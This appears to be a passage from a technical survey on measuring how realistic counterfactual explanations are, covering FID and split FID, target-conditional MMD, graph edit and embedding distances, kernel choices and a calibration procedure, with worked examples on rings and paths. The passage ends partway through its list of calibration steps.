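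Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers on four datasets with reference answers. On every dataset, OAR put at least 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers in the same order as the reference answers did, compared with between 5 and 11 for the deletion check. SimOAR, a simpler version without an autoencoder, just limits the number of random edits. It ordered between 12 and 14 pairs correctly, so most of the improvement came from keeping the rest of the graph, and the weights added at most three pairs.

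The reconstruction loss can also serve as a single-input score for a counterfactual graph, with some precautions. The loss adds up terms for every pair of nodes, so it tends to grow with the size of the graph. This hardly matters when all the altered graphs have the same nodes, but it does when comparing molecules of different sizes. This autoencoder also rebuilds only the edges, so it may miss an impossible atom type. More generally, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to trust a second opaque network, and they recommend SimOAR partly for this reason.

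### Comparing sets of images

For images, the standard distribution distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), originally a measure of the quality of image generators. A pretrained network, Inception V3, turns each image into a vector of features. With $\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ as the mean and covariance of these vectors for the real images, and $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ for the counterfactuals,

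$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2}\right).$$

With a single feature, FID reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations. FID depends only on means and covariances, so different sets can have a distance of zero. For example, if the real values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a set in which half the values are −1 and half are +1 has a distance of zero from them.

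FID is also computed without matching each counterfactual to the input it came from, so a good image generator that disregards the inputs would get a good FID, as Hvilshøj and colleagues point out.

A more common problem is that researchers often compare counterfactuals with the images they were made from. The two sets then share most of their pixels, which strongly biases the score towards methods that barely alter the input, according to *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023). *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) confirmed the bias in an experiment and introduced split FID as a remedy. Split FID divides the images into two halves, compares the counterfactuals of each half with the real images of the other half, and averages the two results. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes repeating this ten times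 and averaging the scores.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) reports both FID and split FID for edits that add or remove a smile in photographs of faces. The method from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* has an FID of 1.27 and a split FID of 3.97. DiME, an older method that changes more of the image, has an FID of 3.17 and a split FID of 4.89. DiME's score is 2.5 times as large on FID but only 1.2 times as large on split FID. Some of the increase from FID to split FID may come from the smaller samples, since FID tends to be higher with fewer images, but this affects both methods. Most of the apparent difference in realism seems to come from how much of the image each method changes.

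### Scores that favour tiny, unrealistic edits

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested whether common scores could distinguish good counterfactuals from bad ones. They used three explainers: Wachter and colleagues' gradient search, which makes tiny changes that look like noise; a search guided by typical members of the target class; and a generative method, which makes larger changes that look realistic to people. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA-HQ (faces). For FID, they replaced Inception with a smaller network. Lower values are better in every column.

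| Explainer | Size of change, MNIST | FID, MNIST | FID, CelebA-HQ | IM1, MNIST | IM1, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 16 | 50 | 206 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Guided search | 43 | 308 | 484 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Generative method | 99 | 91 | 98 | 0.88 | 1.03 |

No single score was reliable on both MNIST and CelebA-HQ. On MNIST, FID ranked the noise-like changes above the realistic ones, while IM1 ranked them correctly. On CelebA-HQ, FID ranked the generative method best, while IM1 was nearly the same for all three methods and slightly better for the tiny changes.

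Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest that the feature network may filter out tiny changes, or that such changes may not affect the means and covariances. The reference set probably also contributed, because they compared the counterfactuals with the test images used to generate them. The generative method also explained a different classifier from the other two, so the table is better evidence about the scores than about the explainers.

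They also found that the scale of the pixel values affects the scores. When they rescaled pixels from a range of −0.5 to 0.5 to a range of 0 to 1 and retrained the networks behind the scores, the gradient method's FID on MNIST fell from 50 to 25, although the counterfactuals were the same. The ranking of the explainers did not change, but comparing scores from two papers that use different scales could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. They recommend combining a realism score with one that tests whether the new prediction also holds for other classifiers.

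### All the data, the original class or the target class

Tan and colleagues argue that comparing counterfactuals with all the real data is not enough, because the densest regions may belong to the original class. A counterfactual can stay in one of those regions, change the prediction through an adversarial edit and still have a high density.

Suppose 90% of the real inputs belong to the original class and 10% to the target class. An adversarial counterfactual lies where the original class has a density of 1 and the target class a density of 0.001. A genuine one lies where these densities are reversed. The overall density is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.90, for the adversarial counterfactual and about 0.10 for the genuine one. The adversarial counterfactual therefore looks about nine times as plausible as the genuine one when scored by overall density, but a thousand times less plausible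 when scored by the density of the target class alone.

Like CounterFlow, Tan and colleagues require counterfactuals to have a minimum density under the target class, which they set at $\tau$ times the density of the background noise. A high $\tau$ restricts counterfactuals to the core of the target class, but also makes edits larger and may leave some inputs with no acceptable counterfactual.

Comparison with the original class is still useful, because an edit may be adversarial if the counterfactual lies much closer to that class than to the target class. IM1 expresses this comparison as a single ratio. The comparison is less informative when the classes overlap, since a genuine counterfactual then lies close to both.

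Evaluators must also decide whether class membership means the true label or the model's prediction. These can differ considerably. For instance, Bechtoldt and Bender's mutagenicity classifier misclassifies nearly a fifth of held-out molecules. Predicted labels are suitable for testing whether a counterfactual resembles the inputs that normally get this prediction, but true labels are better if a chemist wants to know whether it resembles real non-mutagenic substances.

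Images can also be compared by class. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) reports FID separately for explanations in which the classifier gave an attribute, such as a smile, a probability of at least 90% and for those in which it gave a probability below 10%. Averaging over both groups can hide the fact that an explainer adds smiles convincingly but removes them badly.

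### Target-conditional MMD and unequal flip rates

For tabular data, researchers can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distribution distance computed from average similarities within and between two sets. In *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) used a target-conditional version, which compares the counterfactuals for each target class with the training inputs that the model assigns to that class. Before computing the MMD, they used a small network with random weights to reduce each input in both sets to five numbers.

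They included attempts that failed to change the prediction, and explained that neither including nor excluding these is fair. If only successes count, an explainer that succeeds on only a few easy inputs has an advantage, because those inputs needed only small edits. If failures count too, the result depends on how much the classes overlap. A failed attempt still belongs to the original class, but where the classes overlap, it also looks like an ordinary member of the target class and improves the score.

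The table gives squared MMD (lower is better) for three of the explainers compared, averaged over five types of classifier. LORE derives its counterfactuals from simple decision rules fitted around each input. The nearest-instance method returns the closest training input from the target class.

| Explainer | Flip rate, Adult | MMD², Adult (class 0 / class 1) | Flip rate, Breast Cancer | MMD², Breast Cancer (class 0 / class 1) |
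|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | 18% | 0.031 / 0.029 | 26% | 0.109 / 0.080 |
| Samoilescu and colleagues | 99% | 0.036 / 0.043 | 99% | 0.036 / 0.097 |
| Nearest instance | 91% | 0.045 / 0.013 | 100% | 0.050 / 0.153 |

On Adult, LORE had a lower MMD than the method of Samoilescu and colleagues for both classes, although it failed on 82% of the inputs. They attribute the low MMD to the overlap between the classes. The classes in Breast Cancer are further apart, so they expected LORE's failures to raise its MMD above their method's. This happened for class 0 but not clearly for class 1, where LORE's average MMD was slightly lower than theirs and the results varied widely between runs. Their conclusion that the MMD should be judged together with the flip rate and the size of the edits holds in either case.

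The last row shows another limitation. The nearest-instance method returns only real training inputs, which are realistic by definition, yet it had the highest MMD of all the methods tested on class 1 of Breast Cancer. This is probably because the nearest members of the target class lie along its border with the original class and do not represent the class as a whole. Good counterfactuals stay close to their inputs and may be atypical in the same way, so a moderate distance from the target class is not by itself evidence of unrealistic edits.

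Distances also can't be compared across target classes. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types with seven classes, the nearest-instance method had a squared MMD of 0.007 for one of the two largest classes and 0.085 for one of the smaller ones, although all its outputs were again real instances.

### Training data or held-out data

The training data are the right reference set for checking whether the model had to extrapolate, since they show where it had examples to learn from. They are also the right set for checking a single explanation before showing it to someone.

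When comparing explainers, however, held-out data are fairer than training data, because many explainers have also learned from the latter. An explainer that returns memorised training inputs would have a nearest-neighbour distance of zero to the training data, even if it could not generate anything realistic itself. The held-out data should also exclude the inputs being explained, for the same reason as in split FID. *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder for Visual Counterfactuals* (2021) did this by comparing images generated from one part of the test set with 2,048 other test images.

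Each restriction makes the reference set smaller. If a tenth of 4,000 molecules are held out for testing, that leaves 400, and only half of these may belong to the target class. Setting aside the inputs to be explained reduces the number again. A reference set this small may lack a rare but legitimate type of molecule, and a counterfactual of that type will then look unrealistic. To enlarge the set, one can pool several random splits or, if the explainer did not use the training data, include that data as well.

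The following combinations suit common situations. The flip rate belongs next to every score used to compare explainers.

| Situation | Score | Reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one explanation before someone uses it | distance to nearest neighbours, or LOF if density varies | training inputs of the target class, without the original input |
| Checking one row of a table with correlated numerical features | Mahalanobis distance if the class forms one cloud, otherwise estimated density | training inputs of the target class |
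| Suspecting an adversarial edit | distance to each class, or IM1 for simple images | original class and target class, side by side |
| Testing which part of a graph determined a prediction | model outputs weighted by reconstruction loss | all graphs in the dataset |
| Comparing explainers for images | split FID | real images whose counterfactuals are not in the set, from the target class if there are enough |
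| Comparing explainers for tables or graphs | target-conditional MMD, plus the worst single-input scores | held-out inputs of the target class, without the inputs being explained |

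## Measuring distances between graphs and between sets of graphs

Computing the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets of graphs requires a way to compare two individual graphs. Researchers have several such measures, and often report them between a counterfactual and its original input to show how much the explainer changed that input.

### Counting edits

The graph edit distance is the smallest number of edits that turn one graph into another. In *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), an edit can add or remove a node or an edge, or change a node's label.

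Finding the smallest number is difficult because the nodes of a graph have no fixed order. Comparing two molecules of 30 atoms requires matching each atom in the first to one in the second, and there are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to do this. O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models* that the problem is NP-hard. It is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves all cases in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graphs.

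Computing the edit distance between two graphs is NP-hard because an algorithm for it would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is itself NP-hard. That problem asks whether a graph contains a ring that passes through every node exactly once. Suppose a graph has $n$ nodes and $m \geq n$ edges. Turning it into an $n$-node ring takes at least $m - n$ edits, because the number of edges changes by $m - n$. That many edits are enough only if deleting edges leaves the ring, which requires the graph to have contained it from the start. The edit distance therefore equals $m - n$ exactly when the graph contains such a ring.

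Most evaluations of counterfactuals avoid the search. The counterfactual starts as a copy of its input, so the nodes keep their identities and evaluators can simply count the edges that occur in only one of the two graphs. Prado-Romero and colleagues describe explainers that directly minimise this count, the size of the symmetric difference.

The number of edits an explainer makes is only an upper limit on the edit distance. Suppose an explainer takes the path 1–2–3–4–5–6, deletes the edge between 1 and 2, and joins 1 to 6. It has made two edits, but the result is another six-node path, so the edit distance is zero if all the nodes have the same type.

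The modification ratio divides the number of edges added or removed by the number of edges in the original graph. *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density* (2023) instead divides it by the number of edges that occur in at least one of the two graphs, so the result cannot exceed 1. If a six-node ring loses three edges, both ratios are 0.5. Restoring those edges gives a modification ratio of 3/3 = 1, but the second ratio is still 0.5. If an explainer replaces all six edges of the ring with six new ones, the modification ratio is 2 and the second ratio is 1. The second ratio would also be 1 if the explainer only deleted the six edges. Figures from papers that use different denominators are therefore not comparable.

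Neither ratio depends on which edges changed or on node types, so replacing a carbon atom with a nitrogen atom leaves both at zero.

### Comparing substructures and embeddings

Chemists often compare molecules by their fingerprints. A fingerprint records which small substructures a molecule contains, for example every atom together with its surroundings up to two bonds away. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of substructures they share divided by the number that occur in either:

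$$T(G, G') = \frac{|S(G) \cap S(G')|}{|S(G) \cup S(G')|}.$$

If one molecule has 20 substructures, the other has 25 and they share 15, the similarity is 15/30 = 0.5. Unlike the modification ratio, this score usually changes when an atom changes type. But the usual fingerprint records only whether a substructure is present, not how often or where it occurs. Decane and undecane, straight chains of ten and eleven carbon atoms, contain the same substructures of this size, so their similarity is 1.

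An impossible substructure, such as a carbon atom with five bonds, lowers the score no more than any other new substructure does. But chemistry software often rejects such a molecule before computing its fingerprint, so an average similarity may leave out the worst counterfactuals.

A learned or computed embedding is another option. It turns each graph into a vector, ideally so that similar graphs have vectors pointing in similar directions. De Sanctis and colleagues used this approach to evaluate XPlore. For $N$ pairs of an input $G_i$ and its counterfactual $G'_i$, and $M$ embedding methods, they calculated the average cosine similarity

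$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e_{ji}\cdot e'_{ji}}{\lVert e_{ji}\rVert\,\lVert e'_{ji}\rVert},$$

where $e_{ji}$ and $e'_{ji}$ are the vectors that method $j$ gives to the two graphs. They used ten methods. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means that all the pairs of vectors point in the same direction.

Cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the vectors. If an embedding counts substructures, a graph has a cosine similarity of 1 with a graph made of two unconnected copies of it, because every count doubles. Averaging over ten methods can also hide a large change that one of them detected.

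XPlore generally made many edits, but the embeddings of its counterfactuals had high cosine similarity to those of the original graphs. De Sanctis and colleagues take this as evidence that the counterfactuals keep the meaning of the original graph and rely less on unfamiliar inputs to change the prediction. The conclusion about meaning is reasonable if the embeddings capture what matters about the graphs. But high similarity doesn't show that the counterfactuals rely less on unfamiliar inputs, because a tiny adversarial edit would also produce a graph very similar to its input.

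Their other evidence is more relevant to realism. They plotted one type of embedding in two dimensions and checked where the counterfactuals lay among real trees and graphs with cycles. In the examples starting from a tree, XPlore's counterfactuals landed among the graphs with cycles, while CF-GNNExplainer's stayed among the trees. Starting from a graph with cycles, XPlore's counterfactuals sometimes failed to reach the trees. De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that the out-of-distribution problem persists.

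### Why a distance from the input does not test realism

All these measures compare a counterfactual only with its input, so their values don't depend on the rest of the dataset. Guo and colleagues accordingly list domain-specific constraints separately from the distance in their definition of a graph counterfactual.

*Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks* (2021) argues that a smaller edit distance makes a better explanation. In one dataset of brain scans from autism research, the first counterfactual constructed by its search was fewer than 400 edits from the input in 80% of cases. The closest counterfactuals among the real brain networks were about 1,000 edits away on average. Edit distance would therefore usually favour a constructed network over a real one, even though the real one is realistic by definition.

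Villia and colleagues tested whether all the edits in a counterfactual were necessary. For each counterfactual, they applied every smaller combination of its edits and recorded how often the prediction stayed the same. The baseline that tries combinations of at most four edits had a perfect score of 1 on all seven graph-classification datasets, but its counterfactuals were often implausible, so necessary edits can still produce an unrealistic graph.

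### Describing each graph with a histogram

Testing realism requires a comparison with the reference set. The usual procedure for graphs comes from *GraphRNN* (You, Ying and colleagues, 2018), a paper about a neural network that generates graphs one node at a time. Earlier researchers had judged generated graphs by looking at pictures of them or comparing average statistics. *GraphRNN* compares entire distributions, which can differ even when their averages agree.

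The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute a descriptor, such as a histogram, for every graph in both sets.
2. Choose a kernel and calculate the similarity of every pair of descriptors.
3. Combine the similarities into the MMD.

The descriptor removes the need to match nodes, because a histogram does not depend on their order. You et al. used histograms of degrees and clustering coefficients, and also counted the positions that nodes occupy in four-node subgraphs. Chen et al. later applied the procedure to counterfactuals, replacing the four-node counts with the Laplacian spectrum.

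A node's degree is its number of edges, and a **degree histogram** gives the share of nodes with each degree. In a six-node path, the two end nodes have degree 1 and the other four have degree 2, so the shares are 1/3 and 2/3. Using shares instead of counts makes graphs of different sizes comparable.

**Clustering coefficient.** For a node $v$ with at least two neighbours, the clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of neighbours that are themselves joined:

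$$C(v) = \frac{2\,\lvert\{\text{edges between neighbours of } v\}\rvert}{\deg(v)\,(\deg(v)-1)}.$$

By convention, the coefficient $C(v)$ is 0 for nodes with fewer than two neighbours. An edge between two neighbours of $v$ forms a triangle with $v$, so $C(v)$ is above zero only for nodes in triangles. The descriptor is the histogram of $C(v)$ over all nodes.

**Laplacian spectrum.** The normalised Laplacian of a graph is the matrix

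$$\mathcal{L} = I - D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2},$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ has the node degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2, whatever the size of the graph, so a histogram of them can serve as a descriptor. They reflect the structure of the whole graph. If every node has at least one edge, for instance, the number of zeros among them equals the number of connected pieces.

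Each descriptor discards some information, so different graphs can have the same descriptor. A six-node ring and two separate triangles have identical degree histograms because every node has degree 2, but the clustering coefficient is 0 for the ring and 1 for the triangles. A four-node ring and a star with three arms, which is the shape of acetone without its hydrogen atoms, both have the normalized Laplacian eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2, but their degree histograms differ. Using several descriptors is therefore safer.

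All three leave out the types of nodes and edges. If an explainer turns a carbon atom into a nitrogen atom or a single bond into a double one, none of these histograms changes.

A neural network can also supply the descriptors. In *GRAN is superior to GraphRNN*, Touat, Stier and colleagues (2023) trained a graph neural network to tell different kinds of graphs apart, then used its internal vectors to compare generated grids with real ones. They computed a Fréchet distance, the graph counterpart of the Fréchet Inception Distance for images. For grids generated by the GRAN model, the distance averaged about 41,000 or 737, depending on which kinds of graphs the network had learned to distinguish. The generators ranked the same in both cases, but the distances mean little unless the reader knows which network produced them.

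### Choosing a kernel for histograms

You et al. compared histograms with the earth mover's distance, also known as the first Wasserstein distance. If each histogram is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. Changing a node's degree from 2 to 3 therefore takes less work than changing it from 2 to 6.

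For degree histograms, the calculation needs only cumulative shares. If $F_p(i)$ is the share of nodes with degree $i$ or less in histogram $p$, then

$$W(p, q) = \sum_i \lvert F_p(i) - F_q(i)\rvert.$$

The Gaussian kernel converts this distance into a similarity:

$$k(p, q) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{W(p,q)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Identical histograms have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls, and the ranking of methods can depend on the value chosen. The formula printed in *GraphRNN* has neither the square nor the minus sign. The missing minus sign is evidently a misprint, because without it similarity would grow with distance.

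The acetone example from earlier shows how much information can be lost by this stage. Including hydrogen, acetone has seven atoms of degree 1, one of degree 3 and two of degree 4. Joining its two end carbons without removing any hydrogen raises both to degree 5, producing a molecule that cannot exist. Two of the ten atoms change by one degree, so the earth mover's distance from acetone is 0.2. Cyclopropanone, the real compound with one hydrogen fewer on each end carbon, has five atoms of degree 1, one of degree 3 and two of degree 4. Its distance from acetone is also 0.2. With $\sigma = 1$, the impossible molecule and cyclopropanone both have a similarity of 0.98 to acetone.

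### Calculating the MMD

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the descriptors of the reference set and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ those of the counterfactuals. The biased estimator of the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}_b^2 = \bar{k}_{xx} + \bar{k}_{yy} - 2\,\bar{k}_{xy}.$$

Here $\bar{k}_{xx} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j)$ is the average similarity within the reference set, $\bar{k}_{yy} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j)$ is the average within the set of counterfactuals, and $\bar{k}_{xy} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$ is the average between the two sets. The result is close to zero if the counterfactuals are as similar to the real graphs as the graphs within each set are to one another.

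The bias arises because the first two terms compare each graph with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. The unbiased estimator, which O'Bray and colleagues used in their experiments, leaves these comparisons out:

$$\mathrm{MMD}_u^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - 2\,\bar{k}_{xy}.$$

If both sets come from the same distribution and two random graphs from it have an average similarity of $\mu$, the biased estimate is on average $(1-\mu)(1/n + 1/m)$ instead of zero. With $\mu = 0.9$, this is 0.002 for two sets of 100 graphs and 0.02 for two sets of ten. If only edits that change the prediction count as counterfactuals, an explainer that changes few predictions has fewer graphs to compare, which by itself raises its biased score. The unbiased estimator avoids this problem, but it can be negative, in which case it has no real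 square root.

With a kernel between 0 and 1, the biased estimate cannot exceed 2. It is guaranteed not to be negative only if the kernel is positive semidefinite, meaning that $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(z_i, z_j) \geq 0$ for any descriptors $z_i$ and any weights $c_i$. The biased estimate is a sum of this form, with weight $1/n$ for each reference graph and $-1/m$ for each counterfactual. O'Bray and colleagues prove that a Gaussian kernel based on another distance between histograms, the total variation distance, is not positive semidefinite.

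The Gaussian kernel on the earth mover's distance can also fail to be positive definite. Suppose one set contains a four-node path and a four-node graph with every possible edge but one, and the other contains a ring and a triangle with an extra node attached to each corner. The distance between degree histograms is 1 within each set and 0.5 between the sets. With $\sigma = 1$, the biased squared MMD is $1 + e^{-1/2} - 2e^{-1/8}$, or about −0.158, but a squared distance cannot be negative. Changing the kernel to $\exp(-W/2\sigma^2)$, without the square on $W$, gives about 0.049 and makes the kernel positive definite for histograms of this kind.

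### A worked example with a ring and a path

Suppose the reference set contains a six-node ring and a six-node path. One explainer receives two rings and deletes one edge from each, so set A consists of two paths. Another receives two rings and deletes every second edge, so set B consists of two graphs that each have three separate edges.

In the ring, every node has degree 2. In the path, a third of the nodes have degree 1 and the rest have degree 2. In the graph of three separate edges, every node has degree 1. Turning the ring's histogram into the path's requires moving a third of the nodes by one degree, so the distance is 1/3. With $\sigma = 1$, the similarities are as follows.

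| Pair of graphs | Earth mover's distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| two identical graphs | 0 | 1 |
| ring and path | 1/3 | 0.9460 |
| path and three edges | 2/3 | 0.8007 |
| ring and three edges | 1 | 0.6065 |

These histograms involve only two degrees, so the graphs behave like points on a line and the Gaussian kernel is valid for them.

The average similarity within the reference set, including each graph's comparison with itself, is

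$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0.9460 + 0.9460}{4} = 0.9730.$$

The average within set A is 1, because its two graphs are identical. Each path in A has a similarity of 0.9460 to the reference ring and 1 to the reference path, which average 0.9730. Therefore

$$\mathrm{MMD}_b^2(A) = 0.9730 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9730 = 0.0270.$$

The average within set B is also 1. Its graphs have a similarity of 0.6065 to the ring and 0.8007 to the path, which average 0.7036, so

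$$\mathrm{MMD}_b^2(B) = 0.9730 + 1 - 2 \times 0.7036 = 0.5658.$$

Set B is about 21 times as far from the reference set as set A is. Every graph in set A also occurs in the reference set, and set A's distance is above zero only because it contains no rings.

The unbiased estimator uses 0.9460, the similarity between the ring and the path, in place of the average within the reference set. This gives 0 for A and 0.539 for B. An exact copy of the reference set would give −0.054, which shows how noisy the estimate is with two graphs per set.

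The explainer that produced set B also made three times as many edits, so edit distance gives the same ranking here. The two measures disagree if the reference set is instead two graphs, each made of three separate edges. The biased squared MMD is then 0 for B and 0.399 for A, which reverses the MMD ranking, but the number of edits stays the same.

Now repeat the original comparison with clustering coefficients. Neither the ring, the path nor the three edges contain a triangle, so every node in every graph has a coefficient of 0. All the histograms are identical and all the similarities equal 1. For both sets, the squared MMD is

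$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 1 = 0.$$

The Laplacian spectrum does separate the sets. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2 for the ring; 0, 0.19, 0.69, 1.31, 1.81 and 2 for the path; and 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2 for the three edges. When two graphs have the same number of eigenvalues, the earth mover's distance is the average absolute difference between eigenvalues paired in sorted order. The table gives the results for all three descriptors, with exact rather than binned eigenvalues.

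| Descriptor | Set A, biased | Set B, biased | Set A, unbiased | Set B, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree histogram | 0.027 | 0.566 | 0 | 0.539 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laplacian spectrum | 0.007 | 0.089 | 0 | 0.083 |

Distances based on the spectrum are smaller than those based on the degree histogram because the spectrum's values are closer together relative to the kernel width, so a distance of 0.089 in one row is not necessarily better than 0.566 in another.

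### Why clustering says little about molecules

In a molecule, a triangle is a ring of three atoms. Such rings are strained, and most rings in drug-like molecules have five or six atoms. Most molecules therefore have a clustering coefficient of 0 at every atom, like the graphs in the example.

Deleting a bond never creates a triangle, so if neither the inputs nor the reference molecules contain triangles, an explainer could delete every bond and the clustering distance would still be exactly 0. O'Bray and colleagues mention removing edges from triangle-free graphs as a case in which the distance fails to grow as the graphs become less alike.

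The same thing happened in experiments by You and colleagues. One of their datasets consisted of rectangular grids, which have no triangles. The Barabási–Albert model, a simple way of generating random graphs, had a degree distance of 1.860 from the real grids, close to the maximum of 2, but a clustering distance of 0, presumably because its graphs had no triangles either. Clustering was more informative for their protein graphs, where the same model had a clustering distance of 1.706. Those graphs join any two amino acids that lie close together in space, so they are likely to contain many triangles.

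For molecules, Chen and colleagues reported 30 clustering distances across ten explainers and three datasets, of which 28 were below 0.025. They also added the degree, clustering and spectrum distances into a single score. When the clustering distance is nearly zero for every explainer, this score is effectively the sum of the other two.

A high clustering distance can still be a useful warning that an explainer has added bonds that close triangles. In acetone without its hydrogen atoms, joining the end carbons raises their clustering coefficients from 0 to 1 and the middle carbon's from 0 to 1/3. But a low clustering distance is not evidence that the molecules are realistic.

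O'Bray and colleagues recommend adapting the descriptors to the domain. For molecules, histograms of atom types, bond types and ring sizes would cover some of what the standard descriptors leave out. Ring sizes alone would not distinguish the path from the three separate edges, because neither graph contains a ring. Adding the sizes of the connected pieces would, since the path is one piece of six nodes and the other graph is three pieces of two nodes each.

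## Calibrating the distance before trusting it

The worked example with a ring and a path used a kernel width of $\sigma = 1$. The graphs don't require that value, and other widths give very different squared MMDs for the same two sets.

| Kernel width | Set A (two paths) | Set B (two graphs of three separate edges) | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.498 | 1.502 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.566 | 21 |
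| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 25 |

Set B contains the broken-up graphs, yet its distance at a width of 10 is smaller than set A's at a width of 1. A reader therefore can't judge realism from a value of 0.007 alone.

Here B is always further away than A, but the width can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the reference set consists of a ring and a graph of three separate edges. Set C contains two four-node paths, and set D contains a ring and a six-node path. With a width of 1, C is closer to the reference set (0.038 against 0.100). With a width of 0.1, D is closer (0.5 against 1.5). A narrow kernel counts only near-identical graphs as similar, which favours D because its ring also occurs in the reference set. A wide kernel compares little more than averages, which favours C because it has the same average degree as the reference set. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who sees only one cannot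 know that another width would reverse it.

### How kernel settings changed the winner

O'Bray and colleagues examined how much these choices matter in practice. They trained three graph generators (GraphRNN, GRAN and Graph Score Matching) on four synthetic datasets. One consisted of graphs with tightly knit communities, and the others came from the Barabási–Albert, Erdős–Rényi and Watts–Strogatz models of random graphs. They then measured the MMD between generated graphs and test graphs for three descriptors (degrees, clustering coefficients and the Laplacian spectrum) and widths from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$.

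They also used three kernels, one from each generator's original paper. All three were Gaussian, but one used the earth mover's distance between histograms, one used total variation distance, and one, usually called the RBF kernel, used Euclidean distance. They called the generators A, B and C, without revealing which was which, to keep attention on the evaluation.

On the community graphs, switching from the earth mover's kernel to the RBF kernel, with the same descriptor and kernel width, changed which generator ranked first. With clustering coefficients as the descriptor, generator B was clearly best at the widths that separated the generators most, but generator A ranked first at the width used in earlier work. On the Barabási–Albert graphs, where the number of histogram bins also varied, each of the three generators ranked first under some combination of settings.

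They then damaged real graphs by increasing amounts and checked whether the distance grew. Under many settings the distance stayed almost flat until the damage was extreme, and under some it fell. A narrow kernel can cause both problems. Once every damaged graph is unlike every real one, the similarity between the sets is zero and cannot drop further. If the damaged graphs also become less like each other, the similarity within their own set falls, and the MMD falls with it. For example, with a kernel width of 0.1 and the ring and path as the reference set, two identical graphs that are unlike both reference graphs score about 1.5, while two graphs that are also unlike each other score about 1.0.

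All of this concerns generators, but the formula is the same for counterfactuals, so there is no reason to expect it to be less sensitive to the settings there.

### Invalid kernels, slow kernels and blind descriptors

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the bars of two histograms. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues, 2025) attributes its widespread use to its being faster to compute than the earth mover's distance. But a Gaussian kernel is only guaranteed to be valid on a distance that behaves like distance in flat, Euclidean space, where there is one shortest route between two points. O'Bray and colleagues show that there can be several under total variation. For example, emptying the first bar of a histogram and then filling the second is as short a route as filling the second and then emptying the first.

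The squared MMD can then be negative, as in the earlier example with the earth mover's distance. The remedy is again the Laplacian kernel $\exp(-\lambda d)$, which doesn't square the distance and is valid.

Earth mover's kernels are slow. For two sets of 1,000 graphs, O'Bray and colleagues needed 27 minutes with the earth mover's kernel, 21 seconds with the RBF kernel and 6 seconds with a linear kernel, which multiplies the histograms bar by bar and adds the products. They estimated that the earth mover's kernel would take 50 hours for 10,000 graphs at a single width. They therefore recommend using RBF, Laplacian or linear kernels and storing the pairwise distances, so that each additional width takes almost no extra time.

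The drawback of that advice is that the RBF and linear kernels treat the bars of a histogram as unrelated, so changing a node's degree from 2 to 3 counts as much as changing it from 2 to 6. For degree histograms, the unsquared earth mover's kernel $\exp(-W/2\sigma^2)$ is valid and accounts for the order of the bars. It should also be much faster than those timings suggest if the software uses cumulative shares instead of a general-purpose solver.

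A kernel cannot recover information that the descriptor leaves out. Krimmel and colleagues swapped the endpoints of randomly chosen pairs of edges, which changes the graph but leaves every node's degree unchanged, and MMDs based on degrees were poor at detecting the change. *Flatten Graphs as Sequences* (2025), a paper on a graph generator, leaves the degree distance out of its average for one dataset because the value is always zero there.

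### A calibration procedure

The first four steps below adapt O'Bray and colleagues' recommendations to counterfactuals. The fifth uses the statistical test for which MMD was originally developed, and the sixth follows from Krimmel and colleagues' experiments.

1. Measure the distance between two sets of real graphs. This is the floor.
2. Perturb real graphs by known, increasing amounts and measure the distance each time.
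3. Choose the kernel, width and descriptors for which the distance rises with the perturbation, before looking at any explainer's results.
4. Report the distance for every descriptor separately, next to its floor.
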